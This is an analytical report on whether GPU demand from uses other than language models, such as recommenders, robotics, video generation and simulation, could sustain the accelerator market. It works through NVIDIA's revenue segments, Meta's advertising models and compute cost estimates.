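# GPU demand beyond large language models: robotics, science and weather forecasting, and whether they could sustain the compute market

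## What GPUs compute and what counts as demand for them

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers developed the first GPUs in the 1980s and 1990s to draw images, which means repeating the same few calculations for every point on a screen. In the mid-2000s, scientists and engineers recognised that the same design suited their work (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024, *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*). In 2006 NVIDIA, now the largest GPU maker, introduced CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips for work other than graphics. Artificial intelligence researchers soon began using the chips too.

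Companies now buy GPUs mostly to train and run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. But people also use GPUs to select posts for social media feeds, forecast the weather, simulate aircraft and train robots. Rival chips such as Google's TPUs can do this work too, and the term "accelerator" covers both. Whether these other uses could support the market if spending on language models fell depends on how large they are, but even careful estimates could differ widely because the uses overlap with language models.

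### Why matrix arithmetic suits a GPU

A neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. To produce each output number, a layer multiplies a list of input numbers by stored numbers (the model's parameters) and adds up the products. Doing this for many inputs at once amounts to multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers. Many neural network operations reduce to matrix multiplications, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*.

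Each entry in the resulting grid can be computed independently of the others, so a chip can work on thousands at once. The A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU before the H100, has 108 processing units that work in parallel. Each contains Tensor Cores, circuits that, according to NVIDIA, multiply and sum small matrices in a single instruction rather than one pair of numbers at a time.

Large matrices also let a chip reuse the numbers it fetches from memory, which matters because fetching a number takes far longer than multiplying it. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 4.2 million parameters. If the chip processes 512 inputs together, it can use each parameter 512 times per fetch, and it does 315 operations for every byte it moves. If it processes one input at a time, it does one operation per byte. The V100, an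 older GPU, can do about 139 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte from its main memory. The large batch therefore keeps its arithmetic circuits busy, while the single input leaves them idle about 99% of the time.

### Training, inference and simulation

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats. *RoboAlign* (2026) trained the language part of a robot-control model on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs for about 31 hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so that run took about 248 H200 GPU-hours.

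Inference is running a finished model to get an output. The robot model *H-VLA* (2026), which has 7.7 billion parameters, takes 103 milliseconds to compute a robot's next 16 movements on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. A company pays to train each new version of a model, then pays for inference every time somebody uses it.

In a simulation, the programmer writes down the equations that govern a physical system and the computer solves them step by step, with no learning involved. A weather model, for instance, divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the wind, pressure and temperature in each cell to compute what they will be a few minutes later. It then repeats the calculation from the result. Errors can build up from step to step, so a simulation often needs more precise arithmetic than a neural network does.

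### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A number format, as the think tank IFP defines it, sets how many bits of memory each number takes up and what those bits do. Some bits set the range of sizes a number can have, and others set its precision. The 64-bit format, called double precision or FP64, holds about 16 significant decimal digits. A 32-bit number holds about seven, a common 16-bit one about three, and an 8-bit one little more than one. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so NVIDIA's 4-bit format adds a shared scaling factor for every block of 16 numbers. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, but Dongarra and colleagues point out that many scientific fields depend on high precision for valid results. Arithmetic is also faster with fewer bits. By NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 can do 67 trillion operations a second on matrices of 64-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on matrices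 of 8-bit numbers.

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. The research group Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (For chips without 8-bit circuits, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) substitutes the 16-bit speed.)

For example, NVIDIA lists a server with eight B300s, a more recent GPU, at 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The ordinary "dense" speed is half as high, at 36,000 trillion for the server or 4,500 trillion for each GPU. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion makes one B300 equal to 2.3 H100-equivalents, though the ratio differs for other number formats.

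| Number format | H100, trillion operations a second | B300, trillion operations a second | One B300 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 4,500 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit | none (8-bit speed: 1,979) | 13,500 | 6.8 |

The number of H100s a newer GPU equals can depend on the number format. Epoch AI argues that the format seldom matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. This is true of the B300 at 16 and 8 bits, but not of the next generation, Rubin. On NVIDIA's preliminary figures, one Rubin GPU equals 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4.0 at 16 bits. The discrepancy is much larger for the B300 at 64 bits (double precision), because NVIDIA removed most of its capacity for those calculations. Epoch AI counts a million B300s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but a simulation that needs double precision throughout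 would get the peak speed of about 19,000 H100s from them. The H100-equivalent is therefore a poor unit for simulation, though it works well for language models. Even for language models, it measures theoretical peak speed, and real programs run slower.

### Where language-model demand ends

The count is meant to show how much GPU demand would remain if language-model demand fell, so it is best to classify each GPU-hour by what the buyer wants from the computation. A GPU-hour counts as language-model demand if the buyer wants a language model or something one produces, such as text, code or the actions of a software agent. Everything else counts as other demand, regardless of the network's design or who owns the chips.

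Figures for how many chips each company has don't show how much computing goes to uses other than language models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's list of likely users of the rest starts with smaller language-model companies and services that run freely downloadable language models. Robotics, biology, recommender systems and the generation of sound and images come after them, and Epoch AI does not estimate how much each one uses.

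Some cases are hard to classify even with the right test. Many robot controllers, for example, start from a language model. *RoboAlign* trains a language part to reason about robots and an action part to turn the result into movement. Training the action part for one standard set of simulated tasks took two A100s about six hours, or 12 A100 GPU-hours, which equals about 4 H100 GPU-hours at 16-bit speeds. The language part took 248 GPU-hours on H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. All of this training counts as demand beyond language models, because the buyer wants a robot that moves. Counting the language part as language-model demand instead would move 98% of the training into that category.

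When a robot's developers merely download a general model, the earlier training of that model counts as language-model demand. *VLA Foundry* (2026) released one controller built on a downloaded model and one trained from scratch. The first started from Qwen3-VL, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained for its own purposes. The second began as a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, which was then trained to process images and finally to output movements, so all three stages count as demand beyond language models. For now, this distinction barely affects the total. In its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), NVIDIA put its sales for "physical AI", meaning cars, robots and industrial machines, at just over $9 billion in twelve months, while its revenue from all products was $82 billion in the latest quarter alone.

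Recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or advertisements that a user sees, matter far more to the total. New ones often use the transformer, the network design behind language models, and some improve as predictably with more training computation as language models do. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) traces this pattern through earlier work. Recommenders can be much smaller than language models, however. The models in *TGR* (2026), an industrial system, have at most 2 billion parameters and must answer within 50 milliseconds. *PLUM* (2025) is the hardest example to classify because it adapts a finished language model to pick videos by training it further on YouTube data. It still counts as other demand, since YouTube needs to recommend videos whether or not anybody pays for chatbots.

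Counting GPU demand by network design would misclassify most of the computing used by recommenders, which is substantial at Meta alone. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and cites outside estimates that recommenders took about half of its computing in mid-2025. If that split still held at the end of the year, Meta's recommenders accounted for about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 6% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. It is doubtful that the split held, because Meta had by then shifted heavily towards language models. Google's recommenders would add to the total, but Google does not publish their share of its computing.

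Video generators also count as other demand, since the customer wants pictures and sound. This classification is the most debatable, because some of the companies that train video generators also train language models, with the same investors' money and in the same data centres, so a collapse in language-model revenue could also shrink the video budget. Estimates of a lab's total computing capacity don't separate the two either. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Each 10% of that used for video would move 170,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of the world's working AI chips, from language-model demand to other demand.

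When a language-model agent calls a physics simulator, for example to test variations of a wing, the agent's own inference counts as language-model demand. The simulator's GPU-hours count as other demand, because an engineer could have ordered the same runs by hand. But the engineer might not have ordered as many. If a team used to run ten simulations a week and its agent runs a hundred, all hundred count as other demand, even though ninety of them would disappear without the agent. Nobody has published a figure for such runs, so it is sensible to treat any rapid growth in simulation by agents as demand that could fall along with demand for language models.

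The count also has to separate kinds of chip. Epoch AI's totals exclude gaming GPUs and the chips inside self-driving cars, according to its *Methodology*. A robot that runs *H-VLA* on a gaming card adds to GPU demand, but it uses no data-centre capacity and could not make up for the loss of a data-centre customer.

### What it would mean to sustain the market

The easiest test for other demand is whether it could fill enough GPU-hours to keep the installed GPUs busy, regardless of price. If language-model companies gave up half of the world's accelerators and other users took them over at a tenth of the price, many of the owners would go bankrupt even though all the machines were in use.

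GPU owners need rental income that repays what they spent. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has publicly given a figure of $100 billion for 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation, or about $25,000 each. An owner who rents out such a chip every hour for four years must charge about $0.71 an hour to recover that sum, or $1.43 if customers rent it only half the time. The server around the chip, the network, the building and the electricity are extra. Epoch AI puts the typical life of these chips at three to six years, and a longer life lowers the price an owner must charge. This condition looked easy to meet in May 2026, when NVIDIA reported that H100 rental prices had risen 20% since January and that customers were still earning profits on GPUs they had fully written off. NVIDIA has an interest in that message, but Epoch AI also reported that prices had risen, by about 30%. Both reports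 come from a time when language-model companies were competing for every available chip.

Keeping sales of new chips at their present level is even harder. Sales can fall while every installed GPU stays busy, because a fleet that has stopped growing needs only replacements. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, as buyers added around 13 million H100-equivalents. On the generous estimate above, Meta's recommenders would use less than a tenth of that addition, and equipping them would add to sales only once. To keep revenue at NVIDIA and its rivals the same the following year, other users would have to find work for even more new computing power, because each dollar spent on AI chips has historically bought about 30% more computing power every year.

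## What chip sales figures show about other demand

A quick way to estimate other demand is to subtract what language-model companies buy from chipmakers' total sales. NVIDIA is the natural company to try this with because it sells the most GPUs and reports its revenue every quarter. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data-centre products.

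Chip sales figures measure purchases, which can differ a lot from use. A recommender system that runs every day on GPUs bought in 2023 adds nothing to this quarter's sales.

### What each revenue line contains

NVIDIA divides its Data Center revenue in two. Hyperscale, at $60.1 billion, covers sales to hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest public clouds or consumer internet services. The other $47.5 billion came from ACIE, short for "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise". An AI cloud is a smaller company, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out GPUs. NVIDIA reports sales outside data centres as Edge Computing, which covers devices such as PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars (NVIDIA, 2026).

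| Revenue line | Quarter to October 2026 | Language-model demand in it | Other demand in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $60.1 billion | Hyperscalers' own models; GPUs they rent to AI labs | Recommenders, advertising, search |
| ACIE | $47.5 billion | GPUs that AI clouds rent to AI labs; companies' own chatbots and agents | Industry, science, training for cars and robots |
| Edge Computing | $8.2 billion | PCs and workstations that run language models locally | Games, design work, computers inside cars and robots |

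NVIDIA doesn't report other demand separately, because it sorts its sales by customer and device, not by what the buyer computes. Chips bought to serve a single language-model company can even appear in both halves of Data Center revenue. In May 2026 Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that NVIDIA would supply Anthropic through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and through CoreWeave, among others. NVIDIA counts a GPU that Anthropic rents from Amazon as Hyperscale revenue, and one that Anthropic rents from CoreWeave as ACIE revenue. The revenue left after subtracting the hyperscalers is therefore a very poor estimate of other demand.

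It would also leave out the largest known part of other demand, which comes from hyperscalers still moving search, advertising and recommender systems from ordinary processors to GPUs. Kress named this move and the spread of AI products, above all agents, as two forces behind the construction of AI data centres, but did not say how much revenue either brings in. NVIDIA does not report training and inference separately either (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

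Scientific computing is just as hard to find in the accounts. During the October quarter, NVIDIA introduced Rubin HPC, a GPU for simulation and data processing, according to the company announcement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Demand from a laboratory adds to ACIE sales if the laboratory builds its own machine, but probably to Hyperscale sales if it rents from a public cloud.

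NVIDIA's Data Center revenue also includes products that are not GPUs. In the quarter to April 2026, networking equipment made up $14.8 billion of the $75.2 billion total. The company also expected to sell nearly $20 billion of standalone central processors during the year. Dividing Data Center revenue by the price of a GPU would therefore greatly overstate the number of GPUs sold.

### What the merged automotive and gaming lines used to show

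NVIDIA reported revenue from cars and games separately until January 2026. Fiscal 2026, which ended that month, was the last full year with the old categories. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* lists $16.0 billion from gaming, $3.2 billion from professional visualization (mainly GPUs for designers' workstations), $2.3 billion from automotive and $0.6 billion from "OEM and Other". These add up to $22.2 billion, the same total NVIDIA gave for the new Edge Computing category when it recalculated its fiscal 2026 results. The change therefore removed detail without moving any revenue between data centres and the rest of the business.

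Gaming made up 72% of the combined line and automotive only 11%, so strong gaming sales can now look like growth in robots and cars. The old reporting showed that automotive revenue had almost stopped growing. It rose from $592 million in the quarter to October 2025 to $604 million in the next, when it was less than 1% of NVIDIA's sales.

NVIDIA's Edge Computing sales grew by 10% in the quarter to April 2026. The company attributed the growth to workstations and said that consumer demand had fallen modestly, but it gave no figure for cars. By October, sales had reached $8.2 billion, 42% more than a year before, but the total does not show which devices accounted for the increase.

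Edge Computing revenue still grew much more slowly than the rest of NVIDIA's. Its share of total revenue fell from 13% in the quarter to April 2024 to 10% in the quarter to October 2025 and 7% a year later.

The new scheme did bring one improvement, which is a consistent split between hyperscalers and everybody else going back to early 2024.

### What NVIDIA counts as physical AI

NVIDIA put its physical AI sales at over $6 billion for fiscal 2026 and over $9 billion for the twelve months to April 2026. Its total revenue in those twelve months was $253.5 billion, so physical AI made up about 3.5%.

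The physical AI figure must cover much more than computers inside cars. Automotive revenue was only $2.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so at least $3.7 billion of physical AI sales must have come from other products. Robot computers and workstations could just about account for the rest. The old revenue lines outside data centres, excluding gaming, totalled $6.2 billion, but using that total would mean counting all workstations as physical AI, including those architects use.

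The later figure does not fit even on that generous reading. The same three lines earned about $4.9 billion in the last nine months of fiscal 2026, assuming the first two quarters of the year were roughly equal. To reach $9 billion by April, they would have needed another $4.1 billion in a quarter when all of Edge Computing earned $6.4 billion. That would have left only $2.3 billion for gaming, about 40% less than in the previous quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a modest decline in consumer demand. NVIDIA is almost certainly counting some data-centre sales as physical AI.

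NVIDIA's results don't list which products count towards its physical AI total, but its account of robotics suggests an answer. In a September 2025 talk, NVIDIA (2025) described three computers that a robot developer needs, the first being a data-centre system for training large models. Yanko Design's *Every Robot You’ll Ever Own Has 3 Separate Brains* reports a similar account given in 2026 by Deepu Talla, an NVIDIA vice-president, in which one computer trains the robot's model, another tests it in simulation and a third sits inside the robot and controls it. If NVIDIA counts all three, a carmaker that buys a thousand data-centre GPUs to train its driving software adds to physical AI sales, even though the purchase appears under Data Center.

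Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, was inconsistent on the May call about which segment includes physical AI. He told one analyst that he had ACIE in mind when he talked about physical AI, but in his closing remarks he placed physical AI in Edge Computing, the segment for cars, robots and other devices. It most likely overlaps both, in which case adding the $9 billion to Edge Computing would count some sales twice.

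The overlap also limits physical AI's possible share of data-centre equipment sales. If computers inside cars still brought in about $2.3 billion a year and every other physical AI sale was of data-centre equipment, car and robot developers would have bought about $6.7 billion of that equipment in the twelve months to April, or 3% of Data Center revenue for the period. The true share is probably lower, because physical AI sales also include the NVIDIA computers inside robots.

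### The forecast of $100 billion in ten years

In September 2026 Talla said that NVIDIA expected physical AI sales to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion a year within ten years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a similar starting figure, citing the *Wall Street Journal* for sales of about $10 billion a year from robots, cars and drones. Parekh also reports that Huang expects at least tenfold growth in a decade.

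Growing tenfold in ten years requires growth of 26% a year, which would be rapid for most industries but is slow compared with NVIDIA's recent growth. At the October quarter's pace, NVIDIA sells $463 billion of products a year. If physical AI reached the forecast $100 billion in 2036, it would replace only about 22% of NVIDIA's present sales.

The gap will probably widen before it narrows. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that management expects revenue to grow by roughly 75% in fiscal 2028. NVIDIA forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, which would bring fiscal 2027 to about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would then bring fiscal 2028 to about $740 billion, and the $100 billion would be less than 14% of that.

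A tenfold rise is also what NVIDIA hopes for in a market it is trying to create, and recent figures neither support it nor rule it out. The twelve-month total rose from over $6 billion to over $9 billion when NVIDIA moved the end of the period forward by one quarter. That would be extremely fast growth if the company counted the same things both times. A change in what it counts could explain the jump, as could a few large orders for training systems. By late August the total was still only about $10 billion.

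### NVIDIA's case that its demand is diverse

NVIDIA has a strong interest in appearing diversified, because investors see more risk in a company that depends on a handful of customers and one kind of software. When an analyst asked in May why the company had changed its reporting, Huang said that AI is diverse and listed proteins, chemicals, physics and industrial robots alongside language. He contrasted the five or six hyperscalers with the hundreds or thousands of companies in ACIE and predicted that ACIE would grow faster.

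NVIDIA can gain customers without demand becoming less dependent on language models, because every start-up that rents GPUs to run a chatbot adds to its customer list. Huang's explanation of the quarter was consistent with this dependence. He told analysts that demand had "gone parabolic" because "Agentic AI has arrived." Another analyst asked what could lift sales of the two latest GPU generations, Blackwell and Rubin, and related products above the $1 trillion that NVIDIA expected for 2025 to 2027. Huang named a larger share of the leading AI models, then standalone processors mainly for AI agents, then a chip that generates text with very little delay, but not robots, cars or science.

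NVIDIA came to depend more on hyperscalers between April 2024 and October 2026, so its sales do not show demand steadily broadening either. ACIE's share of Data Center revenue was 53% in the quarter to April 2024, 50% two years later and 44% in October 2026. In the two quarters after Huang's prediction, Hyperscale revenue grew by 59% and ACIE revenue by 27%. Half a year is too short to refute a forecast about the next several years, and ACIE revenue is erratic. It fell by a fifth between the April and July quarters of 2025 before recovering.

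Huang can no longer make the argument for NVIDIA, which announced his resignation on 12 November 2026. *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026) covers the first results after the announcement. The board's chair attributed the departure to Huang's personal conduct, so it is not evidence of stronger or weaker demand. Kress, now interim chief executive, presented the new reporting scheme in May, so there is little reason to expect the old automotive and gaming reporting lines to return.

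### A low and a high bound

The accounts still give a range for other demand if every gap is filled with an explicit assumption. The range below excludes games and ordinary workstations because they use no data-centre capacity.

For the low bound, suppose that physical AI is the only other demand. At $10 billion a year it brings in about $2.5 billion a quarter, or 2% of NVIDIA's October revenue. This assumes that hyperscalers bought no GPUs at all for recommenders and advertising and ran them entirely on machines they already owned. It also assumes that no drug company, weather service or laboratory bought anything. Both assumptions are certainly false, so the true figure is higher. (For data-centre equipment alone the bound is lower still, at about $1.9 billion, because some $0.6 billion a quarter probably goes on computers inside cars.)

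The high bound counts half of Hyperscale revenue as other demand, which matches outside estimates for Meta's recommenders in mid-2025. Applying that share to every hyperscaler is generous, since Amazon and Microsoft rent large numbers of GPUs to language-model companies. The high bound also counts half of ACIE revenue. No published figure supports that share, and it is probably too high given how much AI clouds rent to AI labs. Finally, the high bound adds all of physical AI, even though some of it is already in the Data Center figures.

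| Part of NVIDIA's revenue, quarter to October 2026 | Total | Other demand, low bound | Other demand, high bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $60.1 billion | 0 | $30 billion |
| ACIE, apart from physical AI | up to $47.5 billion | 0 | $24 billion |
| Physical AI, in any line | about $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Sum, as a share of all revenue | $115.8 billion | 2% | 49% |

Both bounds rest on the assumption that customers buy networking equipment and central processors in proportion to their GPUs. This is only roughly true, because very large language models need unusually fast networks between chips.

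The high bound of 49% is a generous estimate, but a higher figure is possible. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI labs probably had less than half of the world's AI chips, so the figure could exceed 49% if hardly anyone else runs language models. Even at 49%, losing its language-model customers would hurt NVIDIA severely. Its quarterly revenue, including games and workstations, would fall to roughly its late-2025 level.

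A range from 2% to 49% is too wide to tell whether other demand could support the market. The largest uncertainty is how much of Hyperscale sales comes from other demand, such as recommenders and advertising. Lowering that assumed share from 50% to 20% reduces the high bound by $18 billion, about seven times NVIDIA's quarterly sales for physical AI. An error of that size would outweigh any likely growth in robotics sales over the next few years.

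### AMD, Google and other chipmakers

Including NVIDIA's rivals raises total sales but doesn't clarify how much demand comes from outside language models. AMD, the second-largest seller of data-centre GPUs, reports them together with its server processors, so its accounts don't show GPU revenue separately or what customers use the GPUs for. Google mostly uses its TPUs itself or rents them out through its cloud, and publishes no breakdown of what they compute. Meta has disclosed that it designed its first MTIA chips for recommender systems, but it makes them for its own data centres, so there are no sales to report.

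In May, Huang argued that custom chips suit hyperscalers but not ACIE customers, who want complete systems, and that NVIDIA was practically the only company serving physical AI. The second claim is an exaggeration, since Tesla designs the computers in its own cars. But if NVIDIA does have most of that market, its physical AI sales are close to the world total, and they make up even less than 2% of all accelerator spending once AMD's GPUs and custom chips, which the estimate omits, are included. Including those chips could raise or lower the high bound, because Google runs both recommenders and language models on its TPUs.

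## Recommendation, advertising, video and graphics

Recommenders and advertising are the largest unknown in the estimate, and NVIDIA's management considers them a large source of demand. In May 2026 Kress listed their move to GPUs ahead of the spread of AI products. Six months earlier, on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), management had said that moving hyperscalers' existing work to GPUs and generative AI would account for roughly half of the company's long-term opportunity. This is a seller's forecast, and that half probably includes language models that hyperscalers add to old products, such as those that write answers in a search engine. A better estimate has to start from what a recommender computes.

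### How a recommender picks an advertisement

When somebody opens Instagram, Meta has well under a second to choose an advertisement from tens of millions. A large neural network couldn't score them all in that time, so Meta narrows them in stages. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes a fast retrieval stage that cuts the candidates to a few thousand, followed by ranking models that estimate how likely the user is to click on each one or buy something. An auction then weighs these estimates against what advertisers will pay. Meta repeats the retrieval and ranking on every page load, billions of times a day.

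Recommenders represent each user and item, such as an advertisement, with a row of, say, 128 numbers in an embedding table. Identity numbers would not work, because users 5,001 and 5,002 may have nothing in common. Training adjusts the rows until similar users, or similar advertisements, have similar numbers. To score an advertisement, the computer fetches the rows for the user, the advertisement and things the user has clicked on before, then passes them through layers of matrix multiplication that output a probability.

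### From memory to arithmetic

Embedding tables can hold over 99% of a recommender's parameters, according to Meta (2026), but each prediction uses only a few rows and does little arithmetic with them. Fetching a row of 128 16-bit numbers moves 256 bytes, and adding it to another row takes 128 operations, or half an operation per byte. At that rate, a V100 GPU's arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary processor with plenty of cheap memory was often the better buy.

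Size is a problem too. A trillion 8-bit parameters take up a terabyte of memory, about as much as 13 H100s have. Engineers can shrink a table by making several users or items share a row, but predictions get worse if too many share.

During training, engineers spread the tables over hundreds of chips, and each chip constantly needs rows stored on other chips. A GPU handles part of this traffic with the same circuits that do its arithmetic. Meta found that doing both at once can slow the arithmetic by more than 20%.

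Newer recommenders do far more arithmetic for each row they fetch. Many older models summarized a user's past in a few numbers. A transformer-style recommender processes the history as a sequence, as a language model processes a sentence, and compares the user's past actions with one another. A history of 10,000 actions requires about 100 million comparisons, and doubling its length quadruples the work. GPUs do this kind of calculation well. YouTube is moving in the same direction with *PLUM*, a language model adapted for recommendation.

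Recommenders still run GPUs well below their peak speed. One reason is that users' histories vary from hundreds to tens of thousands of actions. A GPU works best on inputs of equal length, but filling the short histories with blanks could waste half of the computation. Meta (2026) wrote its own software to skip the blanks for GEM, its largest advertising model. It also divided long histories into blocks of 64 actions and compared actions only within a block, which cuts the comparisons for a history of 10,000 actions from 100 million to about 640,000. After these and many other changes, GEM's training runs at 20–25% of the GPUs' peak speed, about double the earlier speed.

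### What Meta's advertising models use and earn

GEM is the best documented case of a recommender that approaches the scale of a language model. It has trillions of parameters in its tables and billions in the network that processes them, and Meta trains it on several thousand latest-generation GPUs. The number of arithmetic operations used to train it quadrupled in the year to August 2026, but efficiency doubled, so Meta needed only about twice as much GPU capacity.

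GEM is too expensive to run every time somebody loads a page. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company instead uses GEM to train smaller models, which choose the advertisements.

These smaller models are growing too. Meta (2026) describes its Adaptive Ranking Model, which has about a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. Meta made the model practical to run by processing each user's history once per request. Older models processed it separately for every candidate, or 2,000 times for 2,000 candidates.

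Meta has reported several gains from these models, mostly on its earnings calls. BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions* reports the earliest of these gains, and Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports the latest. A conversion is a purchase or other action the advertiser wanted.

| Quarter | What Meta changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
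| April–June 2025 | Introduced GEM | About 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook's feed |
| October–December 2025 | Doubled the GPUs that train GEM; adopted a new design for reading user histories | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook, over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
| October–December 2025 | Launched the Adaptive Ranking Model on Instagram | 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click rate among targeted users |
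| April–June 2026 | Combined new models of user behaviour with GEM and the history-reading design | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

Meta measured all of these results itself, and most of them reflect several changes at once, so they don't show what extra GPUs alone would achieve. The GEM improvements on Facebook in the two quarters are also hard to compare, because the later figure includes additional models.

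But even a small gain would pay for the hardware. Meta earned $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), so a 1% increase is worth about $630 million a quarter. Suppose Meta trains GEM on 5,000 GPUs, each costing $100,000 including its share of the servers, network and building, for a total of $500 million. Conversions don't translate directly into revenue, but a lasting 0.25% rise in advertising revenue would repay that in less than a year.

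GEM's training still uses a tiny share of Meta's total computing. Engineers tested part of GEM's code on B200s, according to PyTorch, the software project Meta uses to build its models. A B200 equals about 2.3 H100s in 8-bit calculations, so 5,000 B200s equal 11,500 H100s. That is 0.5% of the computing Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2025, and about 1% of the half that outside estimates assign to recommenders. The other 99% would have to go to choosing advertisements and posts for users, training hundreds of other models and running experiments. Those uses could plausibly be that large, but the gap is also a reason to suspect that the outside estimates are too high.

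Meta's language models need much larger clusters than GEM does. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. PyTorch gives a 750-watt limit for each B200 in the tests, so 5,000 of them would draw under 4 megawatts. Even if the surrounding equipment tripled that, GEM's training cluster would use little more than 1% of a gigawatt.

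### How much runs on Meta's own chips

Meta meets part of this demand with its own MTIA chips instead of NVIDIA's. Meta (2026) says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of them for inference on posts and advertisements, but it has not published what share of the work they do. Meta trains GEM on GPUs, while the system that retrieves advertisements can run on NVIDIA, AMD or MTIA chips.

The share depends heavily on whether chips are compared by arithmetic speed or by memory. Rijo lists the second-generation chip, MTIA 200, at 354 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 128 gigabytes of memory. If Meta had 500,000 of these, they would equal only about 90,000 H100s in arithmetic, or 8% of the computing that outside estimates assign to its recommenders. But they would have as much memory as 800,000 H100s. The H100-equivalent therefore greatly understates how much work Meta's own chips can do for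 the older, memory-intensive recommenders.

Meta is now extending its chips to training, where it still relies mostly on GPUs. The MTIA 300, in production since early 2026, has separate circuits for moving data, so traffic between chips slows its arithmetic by less than 0.5%. On a recommender with 150 billion parameters, 40 of these chips spent about a quarter as much time communicating as an equivalent GPU cluster. Meta did not publish the difference in total training time or cost.

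Meta is still buying other companies' chips. The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) describes Iris, Meta's next chip, as a supplement to the NVIDIA and AMD processors it buys in bulk. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, covers a report that Meta will also run its recommenders on AMD accelerators with a third of the usual memory. If the report is right, Meta could still run recommenders on language-model chips, but it would have little reason to pay full price for features it doesn't want.

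### Why video takes so much computation

A language model writes a 500-word page as about 700 tokens, or word fragments, and runs its network about once per token. A typical video generator turns random noise into a clip over dozens of steps, recomputing the entire clip at every step.

Suppose the video generator and the language model each have 14 billion parameters. A five-second clip might have 80 frames of 832 by 480 pixels, which is well below high definition. A common design divides the clip into 31,200 patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and four frames. The generator might take 50 steps and run its network twice per step, with and without the user's description, to make the video match the description more closely. Over those 100 runs, it would process 3.1 million patches, compared with 700 tokens for the page of text.

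The network also compares every patch with every other patch, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. The clip takes about 170,000 trillion operations in total, some 8,500 times as many as the page of text. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about seven minutes to generate it, and about 12 seconds for a single image at the same settings. These figures are calculated from typical settings, not timed runs. If the language model did ten times as much work per token, the clip would take about 850 times as many operations as the page.

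Video generation could create very large demand for GPUs. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's image and video models would create a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". Meta's apps have 3.6 billion daily users. If each clip takes seven minutes on an H100, generating one a day for every user would require about 18 million H100s running continuously, nearly as many H100-equivalents as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

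But Meta could not afford that at present. At $1.43 an hour, which only recovers the price of an H100 rented out half the time, each clip costs about 17 cents, while Meta's advertising revenue is about 19 cents per user per day. Personalised video will therefore have to become much cheaper before it can spread widely, mostly by using less computation. A generator that needs only four steps and runs its network once per step would cut the number of H100s needed from 18 million to about 700,000. Showing each clip to many people would cut the number further.

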